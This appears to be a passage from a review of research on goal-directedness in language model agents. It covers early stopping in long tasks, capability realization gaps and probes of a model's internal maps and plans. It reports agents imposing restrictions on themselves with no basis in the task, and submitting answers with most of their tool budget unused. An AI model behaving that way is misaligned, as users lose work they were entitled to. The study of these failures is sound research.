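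A model may also be pursuing other goals. Developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, which would conflict with taking many measurements. GD would then be low for the assigned goal, even though the model was using its abilities fully for a mixture of goals. The ratio therefore reflects not just search effort but also coordination, resistance to distraction, and how much weight the agent gives to the assigned goal.

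*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, on 1,050 simulated business tasks of different lengths. As task length grew about sixteenfold, the average share of subgoals that the models completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. Among final answers that failed, the share submitted with less than a quarter of the subgoals complete and more than half of the permitted tool calls unused rose from 2.4% in the shortest tasks to 54.0% in the longest.

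Stopping early with most of the budget unspent does not necessarily show low effort, because Liu and colleagues did not measure what each model could have achieved with the remaining calls. Some models may have wrongly believed they had finished, or not known how to continue. The models were also worse at correcting mistakes in longer tasks. Within seven further attempts, they recovered from 87.9% of failed checks in the shortest tasks and 73.0% in the longest, which suggests that persistence alone would not have been enough.

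*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares performance with measured ability more directly. It uses benchmark scores to predict how well fifteen models would plan, choose actions and recover from errors in simulated banking tasks, and calls the differences between actual and predicted performance "capability realization gaps". The Claude models tended to do better than predicted and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse. But the predictions are based on how other companies' models perform, not on the best a model could do with its own abilities. A model with no gap is therefore typical for its benchmark scores, and may still not be using its abilities fully.

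Models with similar scores can also fail for different reasons. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, 30.2% of the classified failures involved missing or unassembled information, and 18.9% involved restrictions that the model had imposed on itself with no basis in the task. Claude Fable and Qwen had similar overall scores, but missing information accounted for 46.3% of Fable's failures and 24.9% of Qwen's. More effort might have helped a model find the missing information, but it would not have removed a self-imposed restriction.

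### Looking for the map and the plan inside the agent

A failed action can be sensible given what the agent believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read those beliefs from a model's internal activity. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and its instructions showed the whole grid. The model chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

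The model always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Its success at the main task had hidden a tendency to move toward the key even when it wasn't needed. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data.

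They then trained small networks, known as probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were rough, with around 70% of squares correct, but on average placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average across grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Many failures may therefore come from a wrong map, as in the bitter fruit example, rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

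That figure needs a comparison with chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so even an unrelated map would make some mistakes look correct. Overall, the reconstructed maps explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did. 82.5% of moves were optimal on the maps, compared with about 87% in the grid. When the team allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the maps explained more moves than the grid, but extra positions also give any move more chances to count as correct.

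Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activity at a single stage. The best version predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the model reasoned about its move, and 66.5% of the time from activity afterward. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from the pre-reasoning activity, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity therefore seems to contain some information about several moves ahead, though much less about the later ones.

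A probe can find information that the model does not use. To check whether the model used what the probes found, the team replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the team replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. A stronger test would change only the goal's position in the model's internal map and see whether the agent walked to the new place.
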